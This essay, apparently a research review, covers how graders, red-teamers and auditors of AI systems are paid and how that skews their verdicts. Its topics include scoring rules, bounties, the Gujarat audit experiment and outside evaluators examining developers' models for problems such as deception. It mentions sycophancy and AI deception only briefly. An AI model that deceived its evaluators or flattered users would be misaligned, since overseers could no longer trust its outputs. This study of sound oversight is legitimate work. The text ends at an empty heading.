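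On boundaries, C gave a high mark only if the answer reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional. Few did, so C gave 92% of answers a 2. A was satisfied if an answer suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy, and gave scores of 3, 4 and 5. Both positions are defensible. They differ on what an AI ought to say, so a bonus for accuracy would have no correct score to reward.

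The rubric probably made the psychiatrists' disagreement worse. An answer was supposed to score 2 if it had no disclaimer and overstepped into diagnosis or treatment, and 4 if it stated its role clearly and recommended professional care when needed. An answer that had no disclaimer but did not overstep and did recommend professional care fits neither description. If the psychiatrists had recorded separately whether the answer said it was an AI and whether it recommended professional help, they would probably have agreed on both facts. They would still have disagreed about how much the disclaimer mattered.

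Some other patterns look more like bias. B's scores for empathy and boundaries had a correlation of 0.90, even though an answer's warmth need not affect how clearly it states its limits. This could be a halo effect. The correlation was 0.40 for A and close to zero for C, but C's scores for boundaries varied too little to correlate much with anything.

The philosophies also explain the harm ratings less well than Jafari and colleagues suggest. In the rubric shown to the psychiatrists, a 5 for severity means no foreseeable harm. If C followed the rubric, C's high scores mean that C thought the answers the least harmful of the three, and B, who cared most about engagement, thought them the most harmful. Jafari and colleagues instead interpret C's scores as a sign that C saw the most danger in the answers, which would fit C's strictness elsewhere.

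Nobody can tell how much of the disagreement was noise, because each psychiatrist rated each answer only once. The psychiatrists were interviewed after they had scored the answers, so they may have given tidy reasons for scores that partly reflected habit or mood. Only one psychiatrist represented each philosophy, which means the effect of the philosophy can't be separated from that person's general leniency. The evidence that the disagreement was principled is therefore strong for boundaries, where the scores closely match the stated standards, and weaker for the other factors.

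### Researchers judging research proposals

Experts can also disagree this much when most of their differences have other causes. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had ten AI safety researchers score 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their differences in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, so two partners who merely persuaded each other would not raise the figure.

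| Preferences compared | Agreement with the other pair |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Final benchmark: strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least 2 points apart | 77% |

The researchers' first impressions agreed hardly more often than the 50% expected from guessing. Discussion did not help overall. It seems to have helped only when researchers felt sure of their judgement afterwards, and the 68% figure for those cases is based on just 65 comparisons.

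The 77% applies to 92 clear cases, each a choice between two proposals. It is an estimate because often no single researcher outside the original discussion had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues combined scores from two people. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, so the benchmark partly measures how well others match that person's taste. None of these figures measures whether the preferred proposals would lead to better research.

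Agreement rose when researchers were confident and the scores were far apart, as one would expect if they broadly shared a standard but applied it with a lot of noise. If their standards had been opposed, as A's and C's were on boundaries, they would have disagreed even when they were confident.

The recorded discussions support this reading. A language model sorted the disagreements by cause, so the shares are approximate:

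| Cause of the disagreement | Share | Type of problem |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher had misread the proposal | 17% | Carelessness or haste |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | Unclear proposal |
| It was unclear how far a proposal had to answer the question it was written for | 5% | Unclear instructions |
| One did not know of earlier work | 9% | Missing knowledge |
| They expected different things to work | 23% | Prediction that could be tested |
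| They weighed importance, feasibility and novelty differently | 21% | Principle |
| Other | 19% | Unknown |

Only about a fifth of the disagreements were clearly about principle. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals on their own, or six minutes per proposal, which may explain much of the misreading. They earned professional rates for their time, so misreading a proposal did not reduce their pay.

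### Paying for known answers

When graders make mistakes because they misread something or lack a fact, a developer can pay for accuracy by mixing questions with known answers into the work and giving a bonus to graders who get enough of them right. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) analyse this in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* as a contract between a company and an annotator, where the company can check only a sample of the judgements.

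A bonus for accuracy gives graders more reason to be careful when the company checks more of their judgements, because luck then affects the result less. Suppose a grader is right 85% of the time when careful and 70% when careless. If the company checks 5 judgements and pays a $50 bonus for at least 4 right, being careful raises the chance of a bonus from 53% to 84%, which is worth about $15. If it checks 20 and requires at least 16 right, being careful raises the chance from 24% to 83%, which is worth about $30.

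Liu and colleagues conclude that the items used to check annotators should have highly certain answers and resemble their ordinary work. They chose such items from data on people's preferences between AI outputs and tested them in an experiment with incentives. The items revealed annotators' behaviour better than a common type of attention check that tells people to pick a particular option. Such items help a company tell careful annotators from careless ones, but making the careful ones less biased is a separate problem. Bonuses did little to help people catch errors in AI suggestions, even when right answers existed.

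Known-answer items must have answers that are certain, which limits what they can cover. The most certain answers are those experts already agree on. Every psychiatrist would presumably reject an answer that told a patient with psychosis to stop taking medication, so that item doesn't measure a psychiatrist's standard for disclaimers.

A bonus for accuracy can also reward bias if the test items are poorly mixed. If 80% of the fluent answers are correct and 80% of the plain ones are wrong, a grader who approves every fluent answer and rejects every plain one will score 80% without checking anything, and may well earn the bonus. To prevent this, the developer needs the same share of wrong answers in both groups. The bonus also rewards graders for reproducing any errors in the answer key.

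Later outcomes can sometimes provide an answer key for questions that look like matters of taste. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) is a benchmark of choices between two options in long tasks. After human reviewers learned the outcome, 170 of their 172 clear judgements supported the benchmark's label. But people who know that an option turned out well can easily believe it was the better choice all along, so this agreement does not show that the label was right when the choice had to be made.

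Since preference data usually has no true label, *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) considers monitoring annotators either with experts or by their own consistency. Paying graders to give the same answer twice rewards low noise, but a grader with a steady bias can still earn the full bonus. C could have done so by again giving nearly every answer a 2 for boundaries, as could a grader who always preferred the longer answer.

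### Paying for honest confidence

A simple bonus for a right verdict gives graders no reason to admit doubt, but a proper scoring rule does. One such rule pays

1 − (p − x)²

where p is the probability the grader gives that an AI answer is correct, and x is 1 if it turns out to be correct and 0 if it does not. A grader whose true belief is b expects to earn

b[1 − (p − 1)²] + (1 − b)(1 − p²) = 1 − b(1 − b) − (p − b)²

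Only the last term depends on what the grader reports, and it subtracts nothing when p equals b. A grader whose belief is 0.7 earns an average of 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79 by reporting 0.7. Claiming certainty earns 1 if the answer is right and nothing if it is wrong, for an average of 0.70.

The rule rewards graders for reporting their beliefs honestly, even if those beliefs are biased. Suppose a grader is 90% sure of every answer written in a confident tone, but only 60% of such answers are correct. She honestly reports 0.9 because she expects that to earn her the most, but she earns 0.67 on average. Someone who knew the true rate would report 0.6 and earn 0.76 on average. The bias costs her an average of (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09 per answer, so she has a reason to correct it, but only if she sees her results and works out that tone is the cause.

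The rule also needs x, so it cannot settle disputes that have no answer. It works better for predictions. If two researchers disagree about whether a technique will work on a larger model, each can state a probability, and the developer can pay them once somebody has run the experiment.

### When people see the payoffs

In practice, people do not always answer truthfully under a proper scoring rule. *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) tested a version that economists regarded as the best available. It pays in chances of winning a fixed prize, so even people who dislike risk should do best by answering honestly.

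A computer picked either a red or a blue urn, and students at the University of Pittsburgh reported how likely the red one was. The experimenters had already told them the answer, for example 8 in 10, so anyone who reported something else was giving a false report. A student who reported q had a chance of 1 − (1 − q)² of winning $8 if the urn was red, and 1 − q² if it was blue. With a true probability of 80%, the options looked like this:

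| Report | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (true) | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The instructions told every group that an accurate report gave the best chance of winning. The groups differed in what else they learned:

| Additional information | False reports |
|---|---|
| None | 21.7% |
| A description in words of how the computer decides who wins | 24.5% |
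| The exact chances for each possible report, and a calculator that combined them | 32.5% |
| The exact chances for each possible report | 41.5% |

Students who saw the exact chances of winning gave false reports about twice as often as those who were told only that honesty paid. When the true probability was not 50%, more than half of the first group's reports were false, and the false reports tended to be closer to 50%. Many of these students seem to have been hedging. Reporting 70% instead of a true 80% lowers the overall chance of winning by one percentage point but makes that chance much better if the less likely outcome occurs. In another group, students saw no payoffs at first but learned after each round what their reports had earned, and false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

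Students without the figures usually reported the right number, so confusion about the question cannot explain the difference. The students who disliked risk most did not make more false reports. The calculator seems to have helped, which suggests that some students failed to combine the two chances correctly. When Danz and colleagues tried the ordinary quadratic rule, which pays in money, showing the payoffs raised false reports from 25.6% to 39.2%. The *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* reanalysed the original data and confirmed the pull towards the centre, though a reanalysis cannot show whether new participants would behave the same way.

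This distortion can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated an experiment in which men are more confident than women of winning an arithmetic contest. Without the payoff figures, men gave themselves a 15-point higher chance of coming first than women did. With the figures, the gap was 4 points and no longer statistically significant. If graders hedge in the same way, their ratings will understate the difference they see between clearly good and clearly bad answers. Most graders would hedge in the same direction, so they would share this bias.

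Developers don't necessarily have to hide how they pay. Describing the payment rule in words did little damage, and a developer could offer the formula to anyone who asks. Asking without paying for accuracy may also work nearly as well. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, by Daniel Banko-Ferran, Valeria Burdea and Jonathan Woon, compared several payment rules with unpaid questions in an online experiment. According to its summary, the rules' theoretical advantages did not always produce better data.

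### Paying for agreement

When the right answer isn't known, the cheapest substitute is the other graders' opinion, so a developer can pay a bonus to anyone who agrees with the majority. The bonus rewards accuracy as long as most graders tend to be right, and it discourages random clicking.

With a shared bias, it rewards the error. Suppose three graders judge a fluent wrong answer independently, and each has a 60% chance of approving it. The chance that at least two approve is

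0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

A grader who is paid a bonus for matching the majority of three others earns it 64.8% of the time by approving the wrong answer and 35.2% of the time by rejecting it. If she has found the error, reporting it nearly halves her expected bonus. With 25 other graders, the majority approves the wrong answer 85% of the time, so rejecting it lowers her expected bonus even more, although the larger panel looks more authoritative. Graders can also all earn the bonus by approving every answer, from which the developer learns nothing.

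A bonus for matching the consensus particularly disadvantages an expert on a panel made up mostly of crowdworkers. *BayesJudge* (2026) presents a method for estimating a consensus from human labels and AI judges' verdicts. With human labels alone, the consensus followed the crowd's majority and predicted 43.7% of experts' judgements. With AI verdicts alone it predicted 59.5%, and with both it predicted 65.3%. MACE, an older method that weights annotators by reliability, predicted 69.1% of the crowdworkers' judgements but only 38.0% of the experts'. *BayesJudge* did not test payment, but a bonus based on the human consensus would have paid experts to judge more like the crowd.

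Paying experts to agree would be just as harmful to a principled minority. C almost never matched A on boundaries, and to earn a bonus for matching, C would have had to adopt a standard that C considered unsafe. The scores would then have looked reliable, and readers would not have known that a psychiatrist objected.

### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 the economist and psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed a way to reward honest answers without knowing the truth or favouring the majority. His Bayesian truth serum asks each person for an answer and for a prediction of how everyone else will answer. Someone who chooses answer k receives

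log(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + α Σⱼ x̄ⱼ log(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ)

Here x̄ₖ is the share of people who chose k, ȳₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, yⱼ is this person's own prediction for answer j, and α is a positive weight. The first part rewards choosing an answer that is more common than people predicted. The second part penalises inaccurate predictions and is zero when the prediction is perfect.

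The idea is that people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who finds an AI answer misleading will expect more people to find it misleading than someone who sees nothing wrong with it. Each person should therefore expect others, on average, to underestimate how common that person's opinion is. If so, an honest answer has the best chance of being "surprisingly common".

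The table covers two wrong but fluent answers and leaves out the payment for predictions. For each answer, people who approve it predict that 80% will approve.

| | Many notice the error and expect others to miss it | Few notice the error |
|---|---|---|
| Share who approve | 60% | 90% |
| Approval predicted by those who reject | 70% | 60% |
| Geometric mean of predicted approval | 75.8% | 77.7% |
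| Score for approving | −0.23 | +0.15 |
| Score for rejecting | +0.53 | −0.76 |

When a minority of evaluators find an error, the Bayesian truth serum pays them more than the majority if rejection, though less common than approval, is more common than people expected. Paying for agreement would never do this. But when nearly everyone shares a bias and slightly underestimates how widespread it is, the biased answer is the one that is more common than expected, so it earns more. Like a proper scoring rule, the serum is designed to reward people for saying what they believe, which may be wrong.

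Its guarantee also depends on demanding assumptions. Everyone must start from the same beliefs about how opinions might be distributed and update them by Bayes' rule, which few of the students in Nairobi managed to apply even to a mammogram problem. People with the same opinion must draw the same conclusion from it about what everyone else thinks. A respondent does best by being honest only if the others are honest, and the formula above assumes a very large number of respondents. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) explains that Prelec also gave a version for as few as three, but with three psychiatrists, one changed vote would shift the result by a third.

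For principled disagreements, the serum has an advantage over agreement pay because it does not require a correct answer. In theory, C could report a strict standard, predict that few colleagues share it and lose nothing by being honest. The developer would learn what psychiatrists think but would still have to decide which standard to adopt. Graders would also have to trust a formula that few of them could follow. Danz and colleagues' results suggest that explaining it in more detail might backfire, though they did not test this scheme.

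*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* uses Prelec's score to train language models to be less sycophantic. The score's formula is meant for large groups, and it is easier to apply to models because they can answer the same question many times. Training models this way does not show how human graders would respond to the score. A useful test would randomly assign experts to flat pay, bonuses on questions with known answers, pay for agreement, or pay based on Prelec's score, and then compare how many fluent wrong answers each group approved.

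### Paying for the parts that have answers

A developer can often divide a contested judgement into different kinds of questions. For a research proposal, questions with known answers can test whether the grader understood the plan and knows the earlier work. Graders can also state their expectations as probabilities, and the developer can use a scoring rule to pay them once someone has tried the idea. Whoever funds the research must still decide how to weigh novelty against feasibility, since an accuracy bonus can't settle that question.

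The same division applies to the psychiatrists. A bonus could encourage them to notice whether an answer mentions that it comes from an AI, but someone still has to decide whether answers must mention this. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their clinical approach before they start, and keeping the ratings for each approach separate instead of averaging them together. The operator of a crisis hotline could then give more weight to psychiatrists whose approach suits callers in danger. The choice is harder for the developer of a general chatbot, who cannot know whether the next user is in crisis or just curious.

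## What happens when a red-teamer's or auditor's pay depends on what they report?

An accuracy bonus pays as much for a correct "this is harmless" as for a correct "this is dangerous". Other ways of paying people to examine AI systems favour one of these verdicts. A bounty pays for each failure that someone finds and the sponsor accepts, so it rewards finding fault. An auditor who works for the company under examination may earn more in the long run by finding no problems.

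Suppose a red-teamer sees an odd output and thinks there is a 30% chance that it is a real failure. With some invented amounts, her expected gain from each verdict would be:

| How she is paid | If she reports a failure | If she calls it harmless |
|---|---|---|
| $50 for a correct verdict | $15 | $35 |
| $500 for each failure the sponsor accepts | $150 | $0 |
| A flat hourly rate | No difference | No difference |
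| A $10,000 contract that the developer is 20 points less likely to renew after a report | −$2,000 | $0 |

Only the accuracy bonus makes the evaluator's best choice depend on which verdict is more likely to be right. If writing a report takes half an hour and her time is worth $90 an hour, a $500 bounty makes any report worth submitting if it has more than a 9% chance of being accepted. The contract gives her a reason to keep quiet even if she is certain she has found a problem. Many people would be honest anyway, but a developer that relies on their reports should know whether their pay favors reporting or silence.

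### What a count of failures leaves out

Suppose two equally skilled red-teamers test a model, one before a safety update and one after it. Both find the same five failures, but the first needs 50 attempts and the second needs 5,000. The failure rate has fallen from 10% to 0.1%. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 3% to 22% and 0.03% to 0.23%, but they are far from overlapping. A report that listed only the failures found would miss this drop, because the list would be the same before and after the update.

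A bounty of $1,000 per failure would pay each person $5,000. If each attempt takes five minutes, the first earns $1,200 an hour and the second earns $12. Someone who could make $90 an hour elsewhere should stop searching once fewer than 0.75% of attempts succeed. The reports would stop while failures were still fairly common, and the developer could not tell whether the model had become safe or the bounty had become too small. To keep that person searching at a failure rate of 0.1%, the bounty would have to be at least $7,500.

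Measuring how often attempts cause a failure requires a record of the unsuccessful attempts, which testers paid by bounty have no reason to keep. A developer could fix the number of attempts in advance and pay for all of them. If 300 attempts produce no failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 1%. This is the rate for people trying to cause failures, so it doesn't show how often ordinary users would encounter one. Flat pay also doesn't reward effort, and the upper limit would be the same if the 300 attempts were careless.

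Somebody must also decide whether an attempt succeeded. In an early large study, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, recruited 324 American crowdworkers, who made 38,961 attempts to get harmful outputs from language models. Reviewers often disagreed about which attempts had succeeded. About 50 of the workers made most of the attempts, so the results also depended heavily on what those workers thought to try.

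With flat pay, such disagreement mostly adds noise. A bounty can turn it into bias, because red-teamers can resubmit after a rejection but have no reason to question an acceptance. If reviewers accept a borderline failure 40% of the time, and a red-teamer submits three versions of it to different reviewers, the chance that at least one reviewer accepts is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%.

### Severity, duplicates and targets

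If a sponsor pays more for worse failures, the finder gains from a high severity rating and the sponsor saves money with a low one. When a moderate failure earns $500 and a severe one $5,000, both have reason to argue over a borderline case. The final ratings will partly reflect who argued better or had the last word, so they are a poor guide to how dangerous the model is unless the person who rates severity gains nothing from either rating.

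Bounties often pay only the first person to report a failure. Suppose ten red-teamers work separately, and each has an 80% chance of finding an easy failure and a 5% chance of finding a hard one. On average, eight will find the easy one, and seven of them will earn nothing for it. There is a 60% chance that nobody finds the hard one. Refusing to pay for duplicates encourages people to look where others have not, but it also encourages them to report quickly, before they understand what they have found.

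Duplicate reports help the sponsor estimate how many failures nobody has found, and the sponsor loses that information if people stop reporting them. Suppose one red-teamer finds 20 failures, another independently finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second person found half of the first one's failures. If they were equally good at finding the others, their 15 are about half of all the failures, so there are about 30 in total. Together the two found 25, so about 5 remain. In practice, both will tend to find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and makes this estimate too low.

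People who work for bounties also choose targets where they expect to find something quickly and prove it. Sponsors steer them by changing what they pay for. SecurityWeek reports that Google is restructuring its bounties for software flaws to focus on complex problems with memory safety. OpenAI has a separate programme for safety failures, which SecurityBrief US contrasts with traditional bounties for faults such as broken authentication. It is easier to claim a bounty for a harmful answer that fits in a screenshot than for a model that encourages a user's delusions over several weeks. If a programme receives many reports of the first kind and none of the second, that may only reflect which was easier to prove.

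These effects of bounties are deduced from the payment amounts, not from data on AI red-teamers. A large field experiment studied the opposite incentive, to report too little, but it concerned factories.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement for two years. Their sample was all 473 plants eligible for this kind of audit in two industrial regions, and they randomly assigned about half to the new system.

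Plants that stayed in the old system paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but doing one properly at a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost about 40,000. At the lower price, many auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

The new system changed four things:

| Part of the package | How it worked |
|---|---|
| Assignment | The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random |
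| Source of pay | A central pool paid a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year |
| Re-checks | Engineers from independent colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again, without warning the plant |
| Pay for accuracy, second year only | The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000 |

Towards the end of the second year, the same engineers also re-measured pollution at some plants in the old system, without telling the auditors that this might happen. At those plants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant met the standard. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit, where they were presumably less likely to attract attention than very low ones. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. It also reduced plants' average pollution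 by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the dirtiest plants cut their emissions. Those plants faced the greatest risk from accurate reports, since the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm reported more honestly when the plant was not its client, so better auditors joining the new system cannot explain the result.

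One weakness is that plants knew when the auditor was coming and could have run their pollution controls harder that day. An unannounced re-check would then find more pollution even if the auditor had been honest. But plants in the new system had more reason to do this, so their behavior would probably make the reform look less effective than it was.

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. The changes also depend on one another. An auditor could take a higher fee and still invent the readings if nobody re-checked them. Re-checks would do less good if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in work. Random assignment would not help much if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring. Re-checks also need a large enough penalty. If a report has a 20% chance of being re-checked, and re-checks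 always expose false reports, getting caught must cost the auditor more than five times the gain from lying to make lying unprofitable.

Pay for accuracy is the easiest part to isolate because it began a year after the others. Duflo and colleagues found evidence that it improved reporting further, but they had not randomized it separately, and by then auditors had also worked under re-checks for a year and seen how the researchers scored their accuracy. The score averaged the differences between an auditor's readings and the re-checks, counting high readings as positive and low ones as negative, so the payment mostly targeted bias rather than noise.

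Incentives worked far better in Gujarat than in Nairobi, where offering students a month's income barely improved their reasoning. The difference is that the Gujarat auditors already had or could hire the instruments they needed and knew how to use them, but the old system paid them not to measure, or not to report what they found. The Gujarat result is therefore strong evidence that changing who pays can reduce errors that serve the client, but it gives no reason to think that an independent grader would be less impressed by a fluent wrong answer.

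### Who chooses and pays AI companies' evaluators

AI developers now use outside evaluators who face some of the same pressures as Gujarat's auditors. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. METR will publish its own risk assessments. Anthropic cannot veto them, as Boero (2026) also reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

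Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR is funded by donations, has taken no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. But it uses large amounts of free access to the companies' models, including for its own research and engineering.

In September, Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as another evaluator. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic said the money should come from a shared pool or from governments, but that neither source exists yet. Its announcement, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five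 years in building up this kind of evaluation. A firm as large as Accenture might easily survive losing one client, but the specialist unit that leads the work could depend on Anthropic much more.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four outside groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. The groups publish their findings independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The details vary by group. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to examine OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff who take part.

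| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | What the examined company can do about the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | Make payment depend on what it says |
| Gujarat, new system | A random draw | A central pool | Nothing under the scheme |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, if METR agrees | Donors, with free model access from companies | Require redactions |
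| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | More than with METR |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, if Transluce agrees | No fee, but OpenAI covers computing | Request redactions, and block results on models it has not released |

METR and Transluce have removed the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing fees. But an evaluator also needs access, which the developer can withhold. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a broader assessment in early 2027 and have not settled the details, so Transluce could lose that opportunity by annoying OpenAI, even though OpenAI doesn't pay it. No public evidence shows that the need for access has softened any evaluator's findings. The concern rests on the analogy with Gujarat, where auditors also wanted to be invited back.

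There are good reasons to doubt that the analogy is close. Gujarat's auditors competed on price and few outsiders read their reports, whereas an AI evaluator's reputation depends on a public that would notice if it went easy on a company. Its staff may also have joined because they worry about AI. That could bias them towards finding danger, as a bounty does, and refusing the developer's money would not correct that bias.

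### Redactions and limited access

Removing part of a report can mislead readers even when every remaining sentence is true. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still freely state its main conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on redacted material. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, since the report was about how quickly the company's research was advancing. Either way, outsiders had to take much of the reasoning on trust, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

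Redactions don't have to do this much damage. METR assessed four companies together earlier in the year, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, tries to rule out self-serving redactions. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

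Transluce's restriction is more worrying in one respect, because it could hide the most serious findings from the public. Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish the results. Developers may keep a model internal because they doubt it is safe to release. The complete report will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on it but is part of the organisation being examined.

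A developer can also influence a report by deciding what the evaluator may see. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that none of the four groups could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

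By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing publicly about access. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, reports that Apollo's head of research accused OpenAI of limiting the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Whoever is right, the dispute is some evidence against the fear that evaluators will keep quiet to protect their access, because Apollo complained with months of work still ahead. Apollo's agreement helped by giving it the right to explain the limits of its work. Transluce has a similar right and will publish which requests for access OpenAI refused.

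Under a reform like Gujarat's, a shared fund would pay evaluators, someone other than the developer would assign them, and a second team would repeat a random sample of their tests. Repeating a test is harder for AI than for chimney emissions, because two skilled teams may reasonably choose different tests and disagree about what counts as a failure. Logs of every attempt would let the second team at least run the same inputs on the same version of the model. Honest reports might still change little by themselves. Gujarat's plants cut their pollution because they expected the regulator, which could cut off their electricity, to act on the auditors' findings.

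## Which changes to the grading process reduce the bias that remains?

The Gujarat reform worked without retraining the auditors. A developer can likewise reduce bias without retraining graders by changing what they see, the order in which they work and how their scores are combined. Most of these changes cost less than hiring more experts, but each mainly reduces particular biases.

### Hiding the source and varying the order

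To stop a source label from swaying graders, a coordinator can remove names, put every answer into the same layout and withhold the record of who produced each one until grading is over. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial of AI-assisted diagnosis in which the physicians who scored the answers did not know whether a clinician or an AI had produced them. Blinding adds some clerical work and removes a clue that might have helped graders where the content is hard to judge.

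Source labels sway lay readers, but there is little direct evidence of how much hiding them helps experts. The clearest measurement comes from AI judges. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five models score their own and each other's explanations of which kinds of merchant are risky, first with the models' names shown and then with labels such as "Expert 1". Hiding the names shrank the gap between a model's score for its own work and the other models' scores for it by 25.8% on average, so most of the gap must have come from the text itself. A physician who likes a model's style could likewise still favor its answers when its name is hidden.

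Showing each grader the outputs in a different random order stops sequence effects like those among loan officers from becoming a shared bias. In paired comparisons, the position of an answer can also matter. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI judges by showing them the same two news summaries in both orders. When the judges had to choose one, they contradicted themselves by picking the same position both times in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout. Letting them answer "equal" and making them reason through each criterion cut disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%. This made the judges more consistent but not necessarily more accurate, since a judge that called every pair equal would never contradict itself. With human graders, a developer can show answer A first to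 half of them and answer B first to the rest, at no extra cost.

### Judging before seeing the AI's suggestion

Graders who write down a verdict before seeing an AI's suggestion should be less prone to anchoring and automation bias, because they can compare the suggestion with their own judgment. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested this on student teachers at a Chinese university, who read classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. One randomly chosen group answered before seeing an AI's recommendation and could then revise, while another saw the recommendation first. Half of the recommendations were misleading.

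When the advice was misleading, the group that answered first had 1.9 times the other group's odds of a correct final answer (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 2.6). If 40% of the other group's answers were correct, 56% of this group's would be. When the advice was sound, the odds were 0.82 times as high. That difference was not significant, but the interval of 0.60 to 1.13 does not rule out a real loss. If 80% of the other group's answers were correct with sound advice, the point estimate implies 77% for the group that answered first. On these assumed starting points, answering first would improve overall accuracy only if more than about 17% of suggestions were wrong. The break-even point is lower if wrong approvals do more harm than wrong rejections.

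Everett and colleagues' trial fits this pattern. The AI assistant alone did at least as well as the 70 physicians did with its help, so they had little bad advice to resist. Physicians who consulted it first scored 85%, and those who consulted it after answering on their own scored 82%, a difference that could be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who consulted it first scored about 9 points higher. Everett and colleagues also noticed signs that the assistant's supposedly independent analysis followed the physician's answer when it had access to that answer. A grader should therefore record the first verdict where the AI has no access to it.

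Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's gives only partial protection. The dermatology physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study all did this, and they still gave up about a third of their right answers when the AI was wrong. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made an estimate and then saw AI advice. In 560 assessments, they moved their estimate across a 25% threshold to agree with the AI 67 times, and 38 of those changes were from right to wrong. The share of harmful changes depends on how often the advice was wrong, and a developer can calculate it only if graders record their first answers.

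### Returning the results of known-answer items

Developers often use items with known answers to screen or pay graders. They can also tell graders how they did on these items, which provides some of the feedback that grading lacks. To correct a preference for polished answers, the items should include equal numbers of polished and plain wrong answers, and the developer should tell graders their false positive rate for each kind. A single grader may see too few wrong answers to notice the pattern, but if ten graders share the bias and each judges ten wrong answers of each kind, their pooled results could show a 10-point difference between the two rates.

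The evidence that this would work is indirect. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had crowdworkers check factual claims in answers from Google's Gemini. Accuracy without AI help rose from 75.1% in the first round of the research to 82.7% in the last. They attribute the gain to practice, so it doesn't show what feedback would add. Some of the gain may also have come from weaker raters dropping out. The main drawback is that experts must keep writing new items, because graders will remember old ones.

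### Rubrics or paired choices

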